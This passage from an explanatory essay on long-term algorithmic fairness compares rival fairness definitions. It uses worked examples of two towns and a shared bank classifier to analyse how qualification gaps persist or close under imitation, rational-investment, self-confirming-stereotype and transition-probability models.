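*Beyond "Fairness"* (2021), a study of AI in education, describes beliefs that treat mainstream US English as normal and African American Language as ungrammatical or inappropriate. If a college defined qualification by mastery of mainstream English, it could reach equal rates once enough Black applicants had given up their own way of writing. The ranking of the two ways of speaking that produced the gap would still be in place.

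The political theorist Iris Marion Young would say that such a standard also needs judging. Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, describes Sandy, a single mother with a steady job who must leave her flat because a developer has bought the building. Sandy finds a place she can just about afford, but it is so far from work that she has to spend her savings on a car. Then she learns that the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, a common requirement, and she faces homelessness. Nobody has broken the rules. Young calls this structural injustice, meaning harm that results from processes in which many people take part, often without intending the harm.

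Sandy cannot meet the landlord's deposit requirement, so by that standard she is an unqualified tenant. Two groups could meet the requirement equally often while people like Sandy in both groups had nowhere to live. For Young, equal rates could therefore be at most an indication of justice, because she asks whether institutions together support everyone's opportunities to develop and use their capacities. A persistent gap between the groups would still be a good reason to look for a structural cause.

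Researchers in algorithmic fairness disagree about whether their methods can capture structural injustice. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) quotes Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who draws on Young and concludes that algorithmic fairness, in its current scope, does not accommodate structural injustice. The paper itself defines the term more narrowly. Society picks a pattern of distribution, such as the same outcome for everyone, and any departure from that pattern revealed by the decision-making system's data is structural injustice. If the pattern were equal qualification across towns, equal rates would satisfy it by definition. This definition makes structural injustice easier to measure, but it takes for granted the standard that Young wanted to examine.

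The objection is weaker for lending than for admissions. Any lender needs repayment, even a charity that wants to lend the money again, whereas a college can teach good writing without insisting on one dialect. So whoever proposes equal rates has to defend the standard for qualifying first, which is a separate task from accurately recording who meets it.

### Three rival definitions

Researchers have defined long-term fairness in various ways, which Gohar and colleagues have organized into what they describe as the first taxonomy. Three of the alternative definitions are similar enough to equal qualification rates to compare directly.

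Lear and Zhang call their requirement of equal gains "qualification gain parity", and count each person's total change in qualification over the whole time a policy operates:

E[total gain in group A] − E[total gain in group B] = 0

They define the averages causally, as what people would gain under the policy if their group membership were set to A or to B.

Jabbari and Wang write their limit on average scores as

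|μ′_A − μ′_B| ≤ α, where μ′_g = μ_g + Σ_x π_g(x) D_g(x) E[Δ(x)]

The starting average is μ_g. Each term in the sum multiplies the expected change in score for people with score x, E[Δ(x)], by their share of the group, D_g(x), and by the probability that the decision-maker selects them, π_g(x). The tolerance α is a choice.

*Equal Improvability* looks at people whom the classifier has rejected. It requires that the same share of them in every group be able to get accepted with a limited amount of effort, δ:

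P(best score within effort δ reaches the threshold | rejected, group g) is the same for every g

Effort includes only real improvements to a person's qualification, such as a higher salary or better grades, and excludes changes that affect the decision but not the true qualification.

An example shows how these definitions can differ from equal rates. The bank uses a score from 0 to 100 and lends to everyone with at least 60. Ashby's rate has fallen from 90 to 75 per cent, and Barton's has risen from 60 to 75. All qualified people score 80, while unqualified people score 55 in Ashby and 30 in Barton. The bank therefore makes no mistakes and approves 75 per cent of each town. In this example, α is 5 points and δ is 10. The last column of the table gives a contrasting case, in which both towns have gained 5 points and all unqualified people score 55.

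| Definition | Rates of 75% and 75% | Rates of 95% and 65% |
|---|---|---|
| Equal qualification rates | Met | Not met: gap of 30 points |
| Equal gains | Not met: Ashby −15, Barton +15 | Met: +5 in each |
| Average scores within 5 points | Not met: 73.75 and 67.5 | Not met: 78.75 and 71.25 |
| Equal improvability | Not met: 100% and 0% of rejected people | Met: 100% in each |

The state with equal rates fails all three rival criteria, even though it satisfies demographic parity and equalised odds. Its failure on equal improvability is the most serious. A rejected person in Ashby needs 5 more points and one in Barton needs 30, so the 250 unqualified people in Barton have much further to go. *Equal Improvability* warns that such a difference can discourage people from trying, in which case the equality might not last.

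Equal improvability also has the weakness of ignoring differences in rejection rates. In the contrasting case, every rejected person can reach the threshold with 10 points of effort, but rejected people make up 5 per cent of Ashby and 35 per cent of Barton. Bounded effort, an earlier standard by Heidari and colleagues, would detect this difference because it compares the share of each whole group that is both rejected and able to improve. That share equals the rejection rate multiplied by the proportion of rejected people who can improve. If acceptance rates differ, a classifier therefore cannot satisfy both standards unless nobody can improve.

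In the 75 per cent case, equal rates fail the average-score and improvability tests only because unqualified people score lower in Barton than in Ashby, which breaks the assumption of group-independent features. If that assumption held, the result would pass both tests.

Equal final rates would still fail the standard of equal gains. A gap can close only if the group that is behind gains more than the other, so a policy that starts from unequal rates can equalise the gains or the final rates, but not both. Lear and Zhang recognise the problem and offer a second version of the standard, which adds the initial difference in qualification to the difference in gains. For the towns this gives 30 + (−15 − 15) = 0, so the equal rates now meet the standard. The two versions differ on whether fairness requires making up for an initial disadvantage or only not adding to it.

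## How can a shared classifier preserve the gap when people copy their neighbours?

Raab and Liu wanted to explain how a gap in qualification rates can last between two towns that differ only in size and starting rate, when neither has worse schools and the bank doesn't dislike the residents of either. In their model, people decide whether to become qualified by looking at how others in their own town have fared.

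### What people copy

Becoming creditworthy takes money or effort, and nobody in the model knows exactly how the bank decides, so residents look to the examples of people they know. Raab and Liu imagine someone who may start building a credit history because a friend qualified for a loan and now runs a small business. They also imagine someone who may conclude that becoming qualified is a waste of resources, because unqualified neighbours got loans and seem to be profiting from speculative assets.

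Each combination of qualification and decision has a payoff U, whose first subscript is the qualification and whose second is the decision. Raab and Liu assume that qualified people do better when the bank accepts them, and that each payoff is the same in every town. The payoffs below are invented for the Ashby and Barton example.

| Payoff | Refused | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Unqualified | U₀₀ = 1 | U₀₁ = 5.8 |
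| Qualified | U₁₀ = 0.5 | U₁₁ = 2 |

A qualified applicant whom the bank refuses gets nothing in return for the effort of qualifying. An unqualified applicant who gets a loan keeps money that a good borrower would repay.

The fitness of a strategy is its average payoff at the bank's current threshold. For being qualified (W₁) and unqualified (W₀) it is

W₁ = U₁₀ + (U₁₁ − U₁₀) × TPR = 0.5 + 1.5 × TPR

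W₀ = U₀₀ + (U₀₁ − U₀₀) × FPR = 1 + 4.8 × FPR

Because the towns share one TPR and one FPR, they also have the same W₁ and W₀. With Ashby at 90 per cent and Barton at 60 per cent, the threshold is 0, the TPR is 84 per cent and the FPR is 16 per cent, and the fitnesses W₁ and W₀ both equal 1.76.

### Why the ratio of the odds never changes

Raab and Liu update the rates with the replicator equation, which biologists use to describe how competing types spread through a population:

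next s_g = s_g × W₁ / [s_g W₁ + (1 − s_g) W₀]

The denominator is the average fitness in the town, so a strategy spreads when it does better than that average. The unqualified share follows the same rule, with W₀ in place of the W₁ outside the brackets. Dividing the first equation by the second removes the denominator:

next odds of being qualified = present odds × (W₁ / W₀)

The multiplier doesn't depend on the town, so each round multiplies the odds in Ashby and Barton by the same number and leaves their ratio unchanged. Ashby's odds start at 9 (900 qualified people to 100 unqualified) and Barton's at 1.5, so the ratio is 6. It stays 6 after any number of rounds, even if the bank changes its threshold, as long as the threshold is always the same for both towns.

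When qualifying is worthwhile, unqualified people in both towns would benefit equally from it, but those in Barton meet fewer qualified people to copy, so Barton cannot catch up. When it isn't worthwhile, people copy unqualified neighbours instead, and by the same arithmetic Barton cannot fall further behind in odds either.

The equation might look like an odd thing to borrow from biology. Fontanari (2024), in *Imitation dynamics and the replicator equation*, derives it from a simple story about people. At each step two members of a population meet at random, and the first compares payoffs with the second. If the second is doing better, the first copies the second's strategy with a probability proportional to the difference. In a very large population the share P using a strategy then changes at the rate

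dP/dt = P(1 − P) × (π_A − π_B) / Δ

Here π_A and π_B are the average payoffs of the two strategies, and Δ is the largest possible difference in payoff. If P is a town's qualification rate, then π_A is W₁ and π_B is W₀. The factor P(1 − P) measures how often people with different strategies meet. Dividing the rate of change of P by this factor gives the rate of change of the log odds. That rate is (W₁ − W₀)/Δ in both towns, so the ratio of the towns' odds stays constant in this version too.

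Fontanari also shows that the replicator equation fails if the chance of copying is not proportional to the difference in payoffs. One popular alternative, the Fermi rule, adds noise, so people sometimes copy someone who is doing worse. Under any rule of this kind, the ratio of the two towns' odds still stays the same, although the population may settle at a different average. This is because the net movement in a town is P(1 − P) multiplied by a term that depends on the payoffs of qualified and unqualified people, and those payoffs have the same distribution in both towns, since the bank treats equally qualified people alike.

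It does not survive if people can change without an example. Raab and Liu describe the replicator equation as a model of evolution "without mutation", meaning that nobody adopts a strategy except by copying it. Suppose instead that in every round 1 per cent of unqualified people qualify on their own initiative and 1 per cent of qualified people lapse. A town's rate then changes by roughly

s(1 − s) × C + 0.01(1 − s) − 0.01s

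where C is the common effect of copying. This expression is positive at s = 0, negative at s = 1 and quadratic in between, so it equals zero at exactly one rate. Since C is the same for both towns, they can be at rest only if their rates are equal, which in this example means about 73 per cent each. Near that point the gap would halve roughly every 20 rounds. The indefinite gap thus depends on copying being the only way to change, which is a stronger condition than copying being common.

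### A whole line of unequal states

The population stops changing when the two fitnesses, W₁ and W₀, are equal. Both depend only on the bank's threshold, which depends only on the overall qualification rate. Equilibrium therefore determines the overall rate but not the rate in each town, so the towns can still differ.

With the payoffs above, the average is 75 per cent. Ashby and Barton can stay at 90 and 60, at 80 and 70, or at 75 each. On a graph with one town's rate on each axis, these states form a straight line, and only one point on it has equal rates. With three groups the states form a plane, and with more than three, a hyperplane. The starting rates determine which point the towns reach, because they fix the ratio of the towns' odds, and only one pair of rates has both that ratio and the required average.

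With the settings of Raab and Liu's simulations, the overall rate settles near 43 per cent. We can use their equations to calculate the final rates, a and b, of two groups of equal size that start at 50 and 20 per cent. The average of the final rates must be 0.43, so a + b = 0.86. The starting odds are 1 and 0.25, and their ratio stays at 4, so a/(1 − a) = 4b/(1 − b). Together these give 3b² + 2.42b − 0.86 = 0, whose only positive solution is b = 0.267, so a = 0.593.

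| | First group | Second group | Average | Ratio of odds | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% (odds 1.00) | 20% (odds 0.25) | 35% | 4 | 30 points |
| At rest | 59.3% (odds 1.46) | 26.7% (odds 0.36) | 43% | 4 | 32.6 points |

Both groups have improved, but the gap has widened slightly because the same proportional increase in odds adds more percentage points to a rate near 50 per cent than to one near 20. For a given odds ratio R, the gap is widest when the two rates are equally far above and below 50 per cent, where it equals (√R − 1)/(√R + 1). For a ratio of 4, this maximum is a third, and the gap between these groups is now close to it.

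A constant ratio of odds can also go with a small gap. If Ashby settled at 99 per cent, Barton would settle at about 94. Raab and Liu prove that if a population has a gap and settles on the stable line, the gap will never close, but they do not prove that it will be large. Its size depends on how high the average settles.

Group size also matters because it affects the overall rate. Suppose the group that starts at 20 per cent makes up a tenth of the population. The overall rate is then 47 per cent, which is above the resting value, so both groups decline, to about 46 and 17 per cent. The smaller group's rate falls because the larger group's rate was high enough for the bank to relax its threshold, which made it easier to get a loan without being qualified.

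### Who is worse off at rest

At equilibrium, qualified and unqualified people have the same average payoff, so a town's average payoff doesn't depend on its qualification rate. In the example it is 1.76 in both towns, even though the bank approves 772 people in Ashby and only 568 in Barton. Barton has fewer qualified borrowers earning 2, but 64 unqualified borrowers earning 5.8, compared with Ashby's 16.

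If payoffs measure well-being, the model has a permanent gap in qualification and approvals but no gap in average welfare. That is a problem for anyone who objects to the gap because it makes people in Barton poorer. Raab and Liu could reply in two ways. First, they present repayment as in the public interest, so a lower rate may harm people whom the payoffs leave out. Second, although they allow that "success" may mean benefit to the individual, they say that fitness fundamentally measures how well a strategy spreads, and a habit can spread without doing its followers much good. But if they give the second reply, we can't tell from the model who is worse off, so anyone objecting on Barton's behalf has to point to approvals or to some harm outside the model.

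### Which line attracts the population

A state of rest matters in practice only if populations move towards it, as they do here. Suppose the overall rate rises above 75 per cent. The bank lowers its threshold and accepts more people of both kinds. With the payoffs above, unqualified people gain more from this, because a loan is worth an extra 4.8 to them and only 1.5 to qualified people. W₁ falls below W₀, some people stop qualifying, and the average returns to 75 per cent. If the rate falls instead, the bank raises its threshold, which makes qualifying the better choice, and the rate rises again.

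After a one-off change, the average rate returns to 75 per cent, but each town's rate can settle at a new level. Suppose a training scheme raises Barton's rate from 60 to 70 per cent and then ends. The overall rate is now 80 per cent, and the bank lowers its threshold to about −0.14. W₁ is then 1.81 and W₀ is 1.94, so the next round multiplies both towns' odds by 0.93. Barton's rate falls to 68.5 per cent and Ashby's to 89.4. Both keep falling until the average is back at 75 per cent, with Barton at about 63 and Ashby at about 87.

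So the average recovers from the disturbance, but the gap has permanently shrunk from 30 points to about 24. The line as a whole is stable, but no single point on it is, because nothing pushes the towns back to their old positions along it. A temporary shock that hit only Barton would widen the gap just as permanently. The scheme's graduates also have an unintended effect. They make the bank more trusting, which makes qualification less worthwhile everywhere, so Barton keeps only 3 of its 10 points and Ashby loses 3.

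This example has a second line, at an overall rate of about 17 per cent. There the threshold is 1.35, and the bank accepts only 36 per cent of qualified people and 1 per cent of unqualified people. The two strategies again do equally well, but this balance is unstable. If the overall rate falls a little, the bank becomes stricter, qualifying becomes the worse strategy, and the rate falls further. A population that starts below 17 per cent ends with almost nobody qualified.

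That outcome falls under the exception in Raab and Liu's result, in which the gap disappears because everyone becomes qualified or no one does. Even then, the ratio of odds stays the same along the way. As both towns approached full qualification, the odds of being unqualified would remain six times as high in Barton as in Ashby, but the gap in qualification rates would shrink because both odds would be approaching zero.

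Whether the gap can last depends on the payoffs. As the overall rate approaches 100 per cent, the bank accepts nearly everyone, so W₁ approaches U₁₁ and W₀ approaches U₀₁. If good borrowers do better than defaulters at that point, the population continues to full qualification. Because W₁ − W₀ has a single peak as the threshold changes, no stable line then exists short of full qualification. The gap can therefore last only if U₀₁ exceeds U₁₁, meaning that an accepted applicant does better by being unqualified.

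This is plausible in hiring, where an employer may pay two recruits the same wage even though only one of them went through training. It is less obvious in lending, where borrowers who default can lose their home or their access to future credit. If defaulters in the example received 1.5 instead of 5.8, the line at 75 per cent would disappear, and any population starting above about 15 per cent would move towards full qualification. So whether the gap lasts may depend more on what happens to people who default than on the classifier.

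### Equal payoffs and a well-informed bank

This result depends heavily on the assumption that each payoff is the same in every town. Suppose qualifying costs 0.05 more in Barton, perhaps because of bus fares to a college, so that U₁₀ and U₁₁ are 0.45 and 1.95 there. Each round now multiplies the odds of being qualified by slightly less in Barton than in Ashby. The two towns cannot both settle at a mixture of qualified and unqualified people, because a threshold that gives the two strategies equal payoffs in one town gives them unequal payoffs in the other. Ashby drifts towards 100 per cent qualified, while Barton ends near 45 per cent, where the average is low enough to keep qualifying just worthwhile. The extra cost is only about 2.5 per cent of what a good borrower gains, but it widens the gap from 30 points to 55.

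Raab and Liu chose identical payoffs to avoid assuming that one group is inherently different. They show that a gap can last without unequal payoffs. But real communities seldom have exactly the same payoffs, and the example suggests that any difference would eventually matter more than the starting qualification rates.

The result depends much less on the bank knowing exactly how scores relate to repayment. A bank with bad data that still uses one threshold for both towns gives them the same W₁ and the same W₀, so the ratio of the towns' odds does not change. The bank's error does affect where the average settles. Suppose the bank always believes the overall rate is 5 points lower than it is. The population settles when the threshold is 0, which now happens when the bank believes the rate is 75 per cent and the true rate is 80. Ashby and Barton would settle at about 93 and 67 per cent. The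 bank's underestimate raises qualification in both towns and narrows the gap to about 25 points, but does not close it.

The assumption that features are group-independent is harder to drop. If good borrowers in Barton had lower scores than good borrowers in Ashby, a shared threshold would give the towns different fitnesses, which would have much the same effect as unequal payoffs.

### Sealed towns and leaky ones

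Nobody in the model learns from another town, because Raab and Liu require groups to be "functionally impermeable" to the exchange of strategies. The towns affect each other only through the bank's threshold. In *Evolution of social norms for moral judgment* (2022), people can likewise be limited to copying members of their own group while their payoffs depend on everyone, and the groups' strategies are then not independent.

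*Beyond Independent Manipulation* (2026) also assumes that applicants copy successful cases they can observe locally. However, its applicants copy to manipulate the classifier, and the paper studies whether similar individuals get similar decisions. It shows that other researchers find local copying a reasonable assumption, but it is not evidence that people in one town ignore those in another.

Raab and Liu conjecture that even weak exchange between groups would restore equality. Nobody appears to have tested this directly in their model, but an earlier theorem nearly settles the question. *Imitation dynamics in population games on community networks* (Como, Fagnani and Zino, 2020) studies communities whose members sometimes meet and copy people from other communities. The reward for each strategy depends only on how common the strategies are in the whole population. The same is true under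 a shared classifier, where W₁ and W₀ depend only on the overall rate.

Their answer depends on what people do when two strategies are equally rewarding. Under one rule, people may copy anyone they meet, and are more likely to do so the more rewarding that person's strategy is. If every community can influence every other, directly or through intermediaries, the mix of strategies can stay constant only when it is the same in all of them. Under the second rule, people copy only a strategy that is strictly more rewarding than their own. Nobody switches when W₁ = W₀, so Ashby can stay at 90 per cent and Barton at 60 however often their residents meet.

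Within a single well-mixed community, both rules produce the same replicator equation, so we also need to know how people copy to tell whether the conjecture is true.

The first rule seems closer to what Raab and Liu describe, since their residents are drawn to a strategy by its popularity as well as its success. It also matters whether people compare average payoffs or individual results. A resident of Barton sees particular neighbours, not W₁ and W₀. Even when the averages are equal, an unqualified person whom the bank refused has 1 and can envy a good borrower with 2, while a good borrower can envy a defaulter with 5.8. Under Fontanari's copying rule, the movements into and out of qualification are equally strong at a threshold of 0, so they cancel within a sealed town. They no longer cancel once the towns mix, because people from Barton meet more qualified people in Ashby than at home.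 Individual comparisons therefore satisfy the condition for equal rates, and the conjecture holds.

Como and colleagues also prove that if contact is equally strong in both directions and the population starts with W₁ = W₀, the overall rate stays constant while the strategies spread out. Both towns would then converge on 75 per cent, even if the bank kept the same policy.

Once the average is steady, the time needed to close the gap is inversely proportional to the amount of contact. If mixing removed 2 per cent of the gap each round, halving it would take about 34 rounds. With a tenth of that contact, it would take about 340, and if a round is a year, nobody in Barton would notice the gap closing. "Weak exchange is enough" describes only the final state, so a gap can be permanent for practical purposes even when the theorem guarantees that it will close.

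Closing the gap also requires each community to copy from the other. In one example from Como and colleagues, 70 per cent of the population live in a community that copies only its own members, none of whom uses the better strategy. The other 30 per cent copy from both communities, and 47 per cent of this second group go on using the worse strategy because they keep meeting people who use it.

Economists who have modelled integration are less hopeful about weak contact. In *Statistical Discrimination with Neighborhood Effects* (2003), Chaudhuri and Sethi assume that the cost of acquiring skills depends on a person's neighbourhood. As integration increases, skills at first rise in the disadvantaged group and fall in the advantaged one, while negative stereotypes persist. The stereotypes become unsustainable only beyond some threshold of integration. In a 2006 paper on segregated social networks,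 Bowles and Sethi likewise find that inequality between groups cannot last above a certain level of integration. Below that level, it can persist across generations even without discrimination or any difference in ability.

The disagreement probably comes from different assumptions about what holds the gap in place. In Raab and Liu's model, nothing returns Barton to 60 per cent once W₁ = W₀, so even the slightest steady influence from outside will move it. But if having few skilled neighbours makes skills harder to acquire, a disadvantaged group has its own reason to stay where it is, and a little contact may be too weak to overcome it. Real neighbours plausibly provide both examples to copy and practical help with qualifying. To the extent that they provide practical help, the conjecture is too optimistic.

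Data on friendships give some idea of how separate real groups are. Chetty, Jackson and colleagues (2022), in *Social capital II*, used Facebook records to study why Americans of low socioeconomic status have a smaller share of high-status friends than high-status people do. About half the difference came from exposure, since the two groups attend different schools and religious organisations, for example. The other half came from a tendency to form fewer friendships across class lines even among people who share such places. Putting residents of Ashby and Barton in the same college might therefore leave much of the separation in place. But class is far from the impermeable boundary that the model requires. Friendship is also only a rough guide to imitation, because people can copy someone they have only heard about and ignore a friend's habits.

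Raab and Liu also suggest that a policy that treats demographic groups differently might itself encourage people to look to their own group for examples. If the bank set separate standards for Ashby and Barton, a borrower's experience in Ashby would be a poorer guide for an applicant in Barton. Residents would then have good reason to pay less attention to the other town, and contact between the towns would be less likely to close the gap.

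## Does the gap close if people respond to incentives or to past decisions instead?

In Raab and Liu's model, the gap lasts because people in Barton have fewer qualified neighbours to copy than people in Ashby. Other researchers assume instead that people weigh what it takes to qualify against what they would gain, or that a person's chance of being qualified next round depends on whether they are qualified now and on what the bank decided. Under either assumption, the gap between otherwise identical towns closes if they share a classifier and the features are group-independent, but it may close because both towns end up with low qualification rates.

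### People who weigh the cost

Liu, Wilson and colleagues (2019), in *The Disparate Equilibria of Algorithmic Decision Making when Individuals Invest Rationally*, treat qualification as an investment. (This is a different Liu from Raab's co-author.) Acceptance is worth w to anyone who gets it, qualified or not. Becoming qualified costs C, which varies from person to person. Someone who qualifies can expect w × TPR − C, and someone who doesn't can expect w × FPR. People therefore qualify if

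w(TPR − FPR) > C

Let G(c) be the share of a town's residents whose cost is below c. The town's qualification rate in the next round is then

next s_g = G(w(TPR − FPR))

The right-hand side does not depend on the town's current qualification rate. A shared classifier gives both towns the same TPR and FPR, so if costs have the same distribution in both, their qualification rates are equal after one round, however far apart they started.

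Suppose a loan is worth 1,100 to an applicant, and the cost of qualifying is spread evenly between 0 and 1,000 in both towns. When 90 per cent of Ashby's residents and 60 per cent of Barton's are qualified, the bank's threshold is 0. Qualifying then raises the chance of a loan from 16 to 84 per cent, which is worth about 750. Three-quarters of residents in each town have costs below that, so Ashby falls to 75 per cent and Barton rises to the same rate. The average has not changed, so the bank keeps its threshold and both towns stay at 75 per cent.

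The qualification rate can take longer to settle than the gap between groups. If the bank served Barton and Colby, which start at 60 and 30 per cent, its threshold would be 0.65 and both towns would reach 65 per cent after one round. The bank would then relax its threshold, and both towns' rates would rise to 73 and then 75 per cent.

The gap closes this fast because, in Liu and colleagues' model, a new group of people decides in each round whether to become qualified, and nobody carries over a qualification from the round before. That assumption is reasonable for school leavers choosing whether to train for a trade, but poor for credit histories, which take years to build. If a round is a generation, closing the gap in one round also takes a long time.

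People must also judge their chances correctly. Liu and colleagues assume they do this by watching what happens to members of their own group. If residents of Barton thought that qualifying would raise their chance of a loan by 55 percentage points instead of 68, only about 60 per cent of them would qualify, even though the bank treated them exactly like residents of Ashby. With enough local examples, they should eventually correct the mistake.

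### How identical groups can stay unequal

The same response to incentives can keep the qualification rates of identical groups apart if the decision-maker judges the groups by different standards. Coate and Loury (1993), in *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, asked how employers could keep believing that one group is less productive when experience might prove them wrong. In their model, an employer sees a worker's group and test result, but not whether the worker has made the investment that a better job requires, such as working hard at school. An employer who thinks few members of a group are qualified demands a better test result from them. If the tougher standard makes the investment less worthwhile, few of them invest, which confirms the employer's belief.

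A belief s about a group's qualification rate confirms itself when

s = G(w[TPR(s) − FPR(s)])

Here TPR(s) and FPR(s) are the true and false positive rates when the employer sets the best standard for a group with qualification rate s. Identical groups can remain unequal only if this equation has more than one solution. With the costs and scores used so far, Ashby and Barton would both end at 75 per cent even under separate thresholds, because that is the only rate above zero that is both self-confirming and stable.

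Coate and Loury also give a simple example with two such rates, using a test that has three possible results. The numbers here are chosen to fit the two towns. Among qualified applicants, 40 per cent pass and 60 per cent get an unclear result. Among unqualified applicants, 40 per cent get an unclear result and 60 per cent fail. A loan is now worth 1,500, and costs are still spread evenly from 0 to 1,000. The bank lends to everyone who passes and nobody who fails, so it only has to decide about unclear results. As before, it lends if the chance of repayment is above 75 per cent.

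| | Ashby | Barton |
|---|---|---|
| Qualification rate the bank expects | 90% | 60% |
| Unclear results, qualified applicants | 540 | 360 |
| Unclear results, unqualified applicants | 40 | 160 |
| Share of unclear applicants who would repay | 93% | 69% |
| Bank's decision on unclear results | Lend | Refuse |
| Chance of a loan if qualified | 100% | 40% |
| Chance of a loan if unqualified | 40% | 0% |
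| Value of qualifying | 900 | 600 |
| Share of residents who qualify | 90% | 60% |

The last row matches the first, so the bank never sees evidence against its beliefs. *Ban The Box?* (2022) describes group membership in this kind of model as an "equilibrium selection device". The towns have the same costs, rewards and test, and the address only determines which of the two self-confirming rates applies. It would be wrong to conclude from the bank's accurate records that people in Barton are naturally less reliable.

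Both sides lose by this. The bank earns 78,000 a round from Ashby and only 24,000 from Barton. But a myopic bank won't start lending on unclear results in Barton, because it would first lose 12,000 on the current applicants, who made their choices under the old standard.

In Coate and Loury's labour market, even a far-sighted employer could do nothing alone, because workers do not know which employer they will meet and so respond to the standards of employers in general. A single bank serving both towns has more power. *Learning In Reverse Causal Strategic Environments With Ramifications on Two Sided Markets* (2024) studies an employer who anticipates how workers will respond, and finds conditions under which that employer is both able and motivated to steer the market towards equality.

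A change of expectations might also be enough. If the bank came to believe that Barton's rate was 70 per cent, it would lend on unclear results, and 90 per cent of residents would then qualify, more than the bank had expected. However, *A Search Model of Statistical Discrimination* (2020) reports that Kim and Loury (2018) studied a version with overlapping generations and found that whether such an escape is possible depends on the parameters.

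### What one standard prevents, and what it doesn't

A bank that ignores addresses must treat unclear results the same way in both towns. Between them, the towns have 900 qualified and 200 unqualified applicants with unclear results. About 82 per cent of these applicants would repay, so the bank lends to them all. Qualifying is then worth 900 in both towns, and Barton's qualification rate rises to 90 per cent in the next round.

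Coate and Loury make the same point about hiring. If employers had to treat equal test scores equally, the two groups would have the same incentive to invest and would do so at the same rate. They set this remedy aside because a regulator could enforce it only by seeing everything the employer saw. They give the example of an outsider trying to judge whether a university applied the same standard in two tenure decisions. A lender that applies a cut-off to a recorded score is much easier to check. For employers, Coate and Loury instead consider a requirement of equal assignment rates, which may or may not break the trap.

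A single standard prevents the towns from getting stuck at different rates, but both can still get stuck at the same low rate. Suppose Ashby has only 200 applicants and Barton has 1,800, with rates of 90 and 60 per cent as before. Only about 72 per cent of applicants with unclear results would now repay, so the bank refuses them in both towns, and both settle at 60 per cent. The gap closes because Ashby's rate falls by 30 points, with no gain for Barton.

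With separate standards, neither town's rate affects the other. *Recent Contributions to Theories of Discrimination* (2022), a survey, notes that in Coate and Loury's model the disadvantaged group could move to the better equilibrium without affecting anyone else. Under a shared standard, the towns' interests may conflict. Barton gains from sharing a pool with Ashby when the towns are equal in size, and Ashby loses from it when Barton is nine times as large. Liu and colleagues also find that separate rules can keep a group's rate low if the most profitable rule for that group alone discourages investment more than the joint rule would.

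### Unequal costs

Equality after one round also depends on costs having the same distribution in both towns. If they don't, the gap settles at

G_Ashby(w(TPR − FPR)) − G_Barton(w(TPR − FPR))

Liu and colleagues give the example of low-income families who must borrow at high interest to pay for college. Suppose the cost of qualifying is spread evenly from 0 to 1,000 in Ashby but from 0 to 1,500 in Barton, and the towns are again equal in size. A shared standard that accepts unclear results makes qualifying worth 900 to everybody. This covers the cost for 90 per cent of people in Ashby and 60 per cent in Barton. The pool of unclear results is the same as before, so the bank has no reason to change its standard, and the 30-point gap is permanent.

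So rates of 90 and 60 per cent could reflect separate standards and equal costs, or one standard and unequal costs. Moving to a single standard would close the gap in the first case. In the second, the bank already has a single standard, so someone would have to lower the cost of qualifying in Barton.

Even when costs are unequal, a shared standard protects the disadvantaged town from a further loss. If the bank judged Barton separately, it would refuse applicants there with unclear results, so qualifying would be worth only 600 and the town's qualification rate would fall to 40 per cent. The gap between the towns would then be 50 points, only 30 of which would come directly from the higher costs.

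Small differences in cost matter much less here than under imitation. If costs in Barton ran up to 1,050 instead of 1,500, about 86 per cent of its residents would qualify, leaving a gap of 4 points. A tiny extra cost nearly doubled the gap under imitation because the disadvantage compounds each round, whereas here an extra cost excludes only people whose costs were already close to the limit.

### People whose past carries over

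In Liu and colleagues' model, investment does not depend on earlier rounds. In Zhang and colleagues' model, a person's chance of being qualified in the next round depends on whether they are qualified now and whether the bank accepts them. This requires four transition probabilities. T₁₁ is the chance that a qualified person stays qualified after being accepted, and T₁₀ is the chance after being refused. T₀₁ and T₀₀ are the chances that an unqualified person becomes qualified after being accepted and refused, respectively.

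Getting a loan can affect these chances in two ways. It may give people resources or encouragement that help them become or remain qualified, which Zhang and colleagues call the "leg-up" effect. It may also make people feel they no longer need to try, which is the "lack of motivation" effect. Both can occur at once, and the probabilities reflect the net result. The leg-up effect dominates if acceptance raises the chances of qualified and unqualified people alike (T₁₁ ≥ T₁₀ and T₀₁ ≥ T₀₀), and lack of motivation dominates if it lowers both. In the two remaining cases, acceptance helps one kind of person and hinders the other.

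Zhang and colleagues mostly study separate thresholds for each group, because they want to test fairness constraints that a decision-maker can satisfy exactly. But their equation also shows what happens under a shared threshold. Averaging over the bank's decisions gives a qualified person's overall chance of staying qualified and an unqualified person's overall chance of joining them:

stay = TPR × T₁₁ + (1 − TPR) × T₁₀

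join = FPR × T₀₁ + (1 − FPR) × T₀₀

The next qualification rate is then

next s_g = stay × s_g + join × (1 − s_g) = join + (stay − join) × s_g

If the transition probabilities are the same in both towns, so are "stay" and "join". Subtracting one town's equation from the other's removes the "join" that stands alone:

next gap = (stay − join) × present gap

Both chances lie strictly between 0 and 1, so their difference is smaller than 1 in size and the gap shrinks. (If "join" is the larger of the two, the factor is negative, and the towns swap places each round while the gap between them narrows.)

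The bank can change the factor by changing its threshold, but it cannot stop the gap from closing. "Stay" and "join" are both averages of the four transition probabilities, so their difference cannot exceed the difference between the largest and smallest of the four.

For an example, let 90 per cent of accepted and 60 per cent of refused qualified people stay qualified, and let 40 per cent of accepted and 10 per cent of refused unqualified people become qualified. With a TPR of 0.84 and an FPR of 0.16,

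stay = 0.84 × 0.9 + 0.16 × 0.6 = 0.852

join = 0.16 × 0.4 + 0.84 × 0.1 = 0.148

The factor is 0.852 − 0.148, or about 0.70, so the gap halves roughly every two rounds. The table shows the towns when the bank keeps its threshold at 0 and when it resets the threshold each round to suit the new average.

| Rounds | Ashby and Barton, threshold fixed | Ashby and Barton, threshold reset |
|---|---|---|
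| 0 | 90% and 60% | 90% and 60% |
| 1 | 78% and 57% | 78% and 57% |
| 2 | 70% and 55% | 68% and 54% |
| 5 | 57% and 52% | 49% and 44% |
| In the end | 50% and 50% | 30% and 30% |

The gap closes at about the same speed in both cases, but the towns' qualification rates end up 20 points lower when the bank keeps adjusting. As fewer people qualify, the bank becomes stricter, so fewer people get a loan and the advantage it brings. The final state meets Raab and Liu's definition of long-term fairness, even though Barton has lost half its qualified people and Ashby two-thirds.

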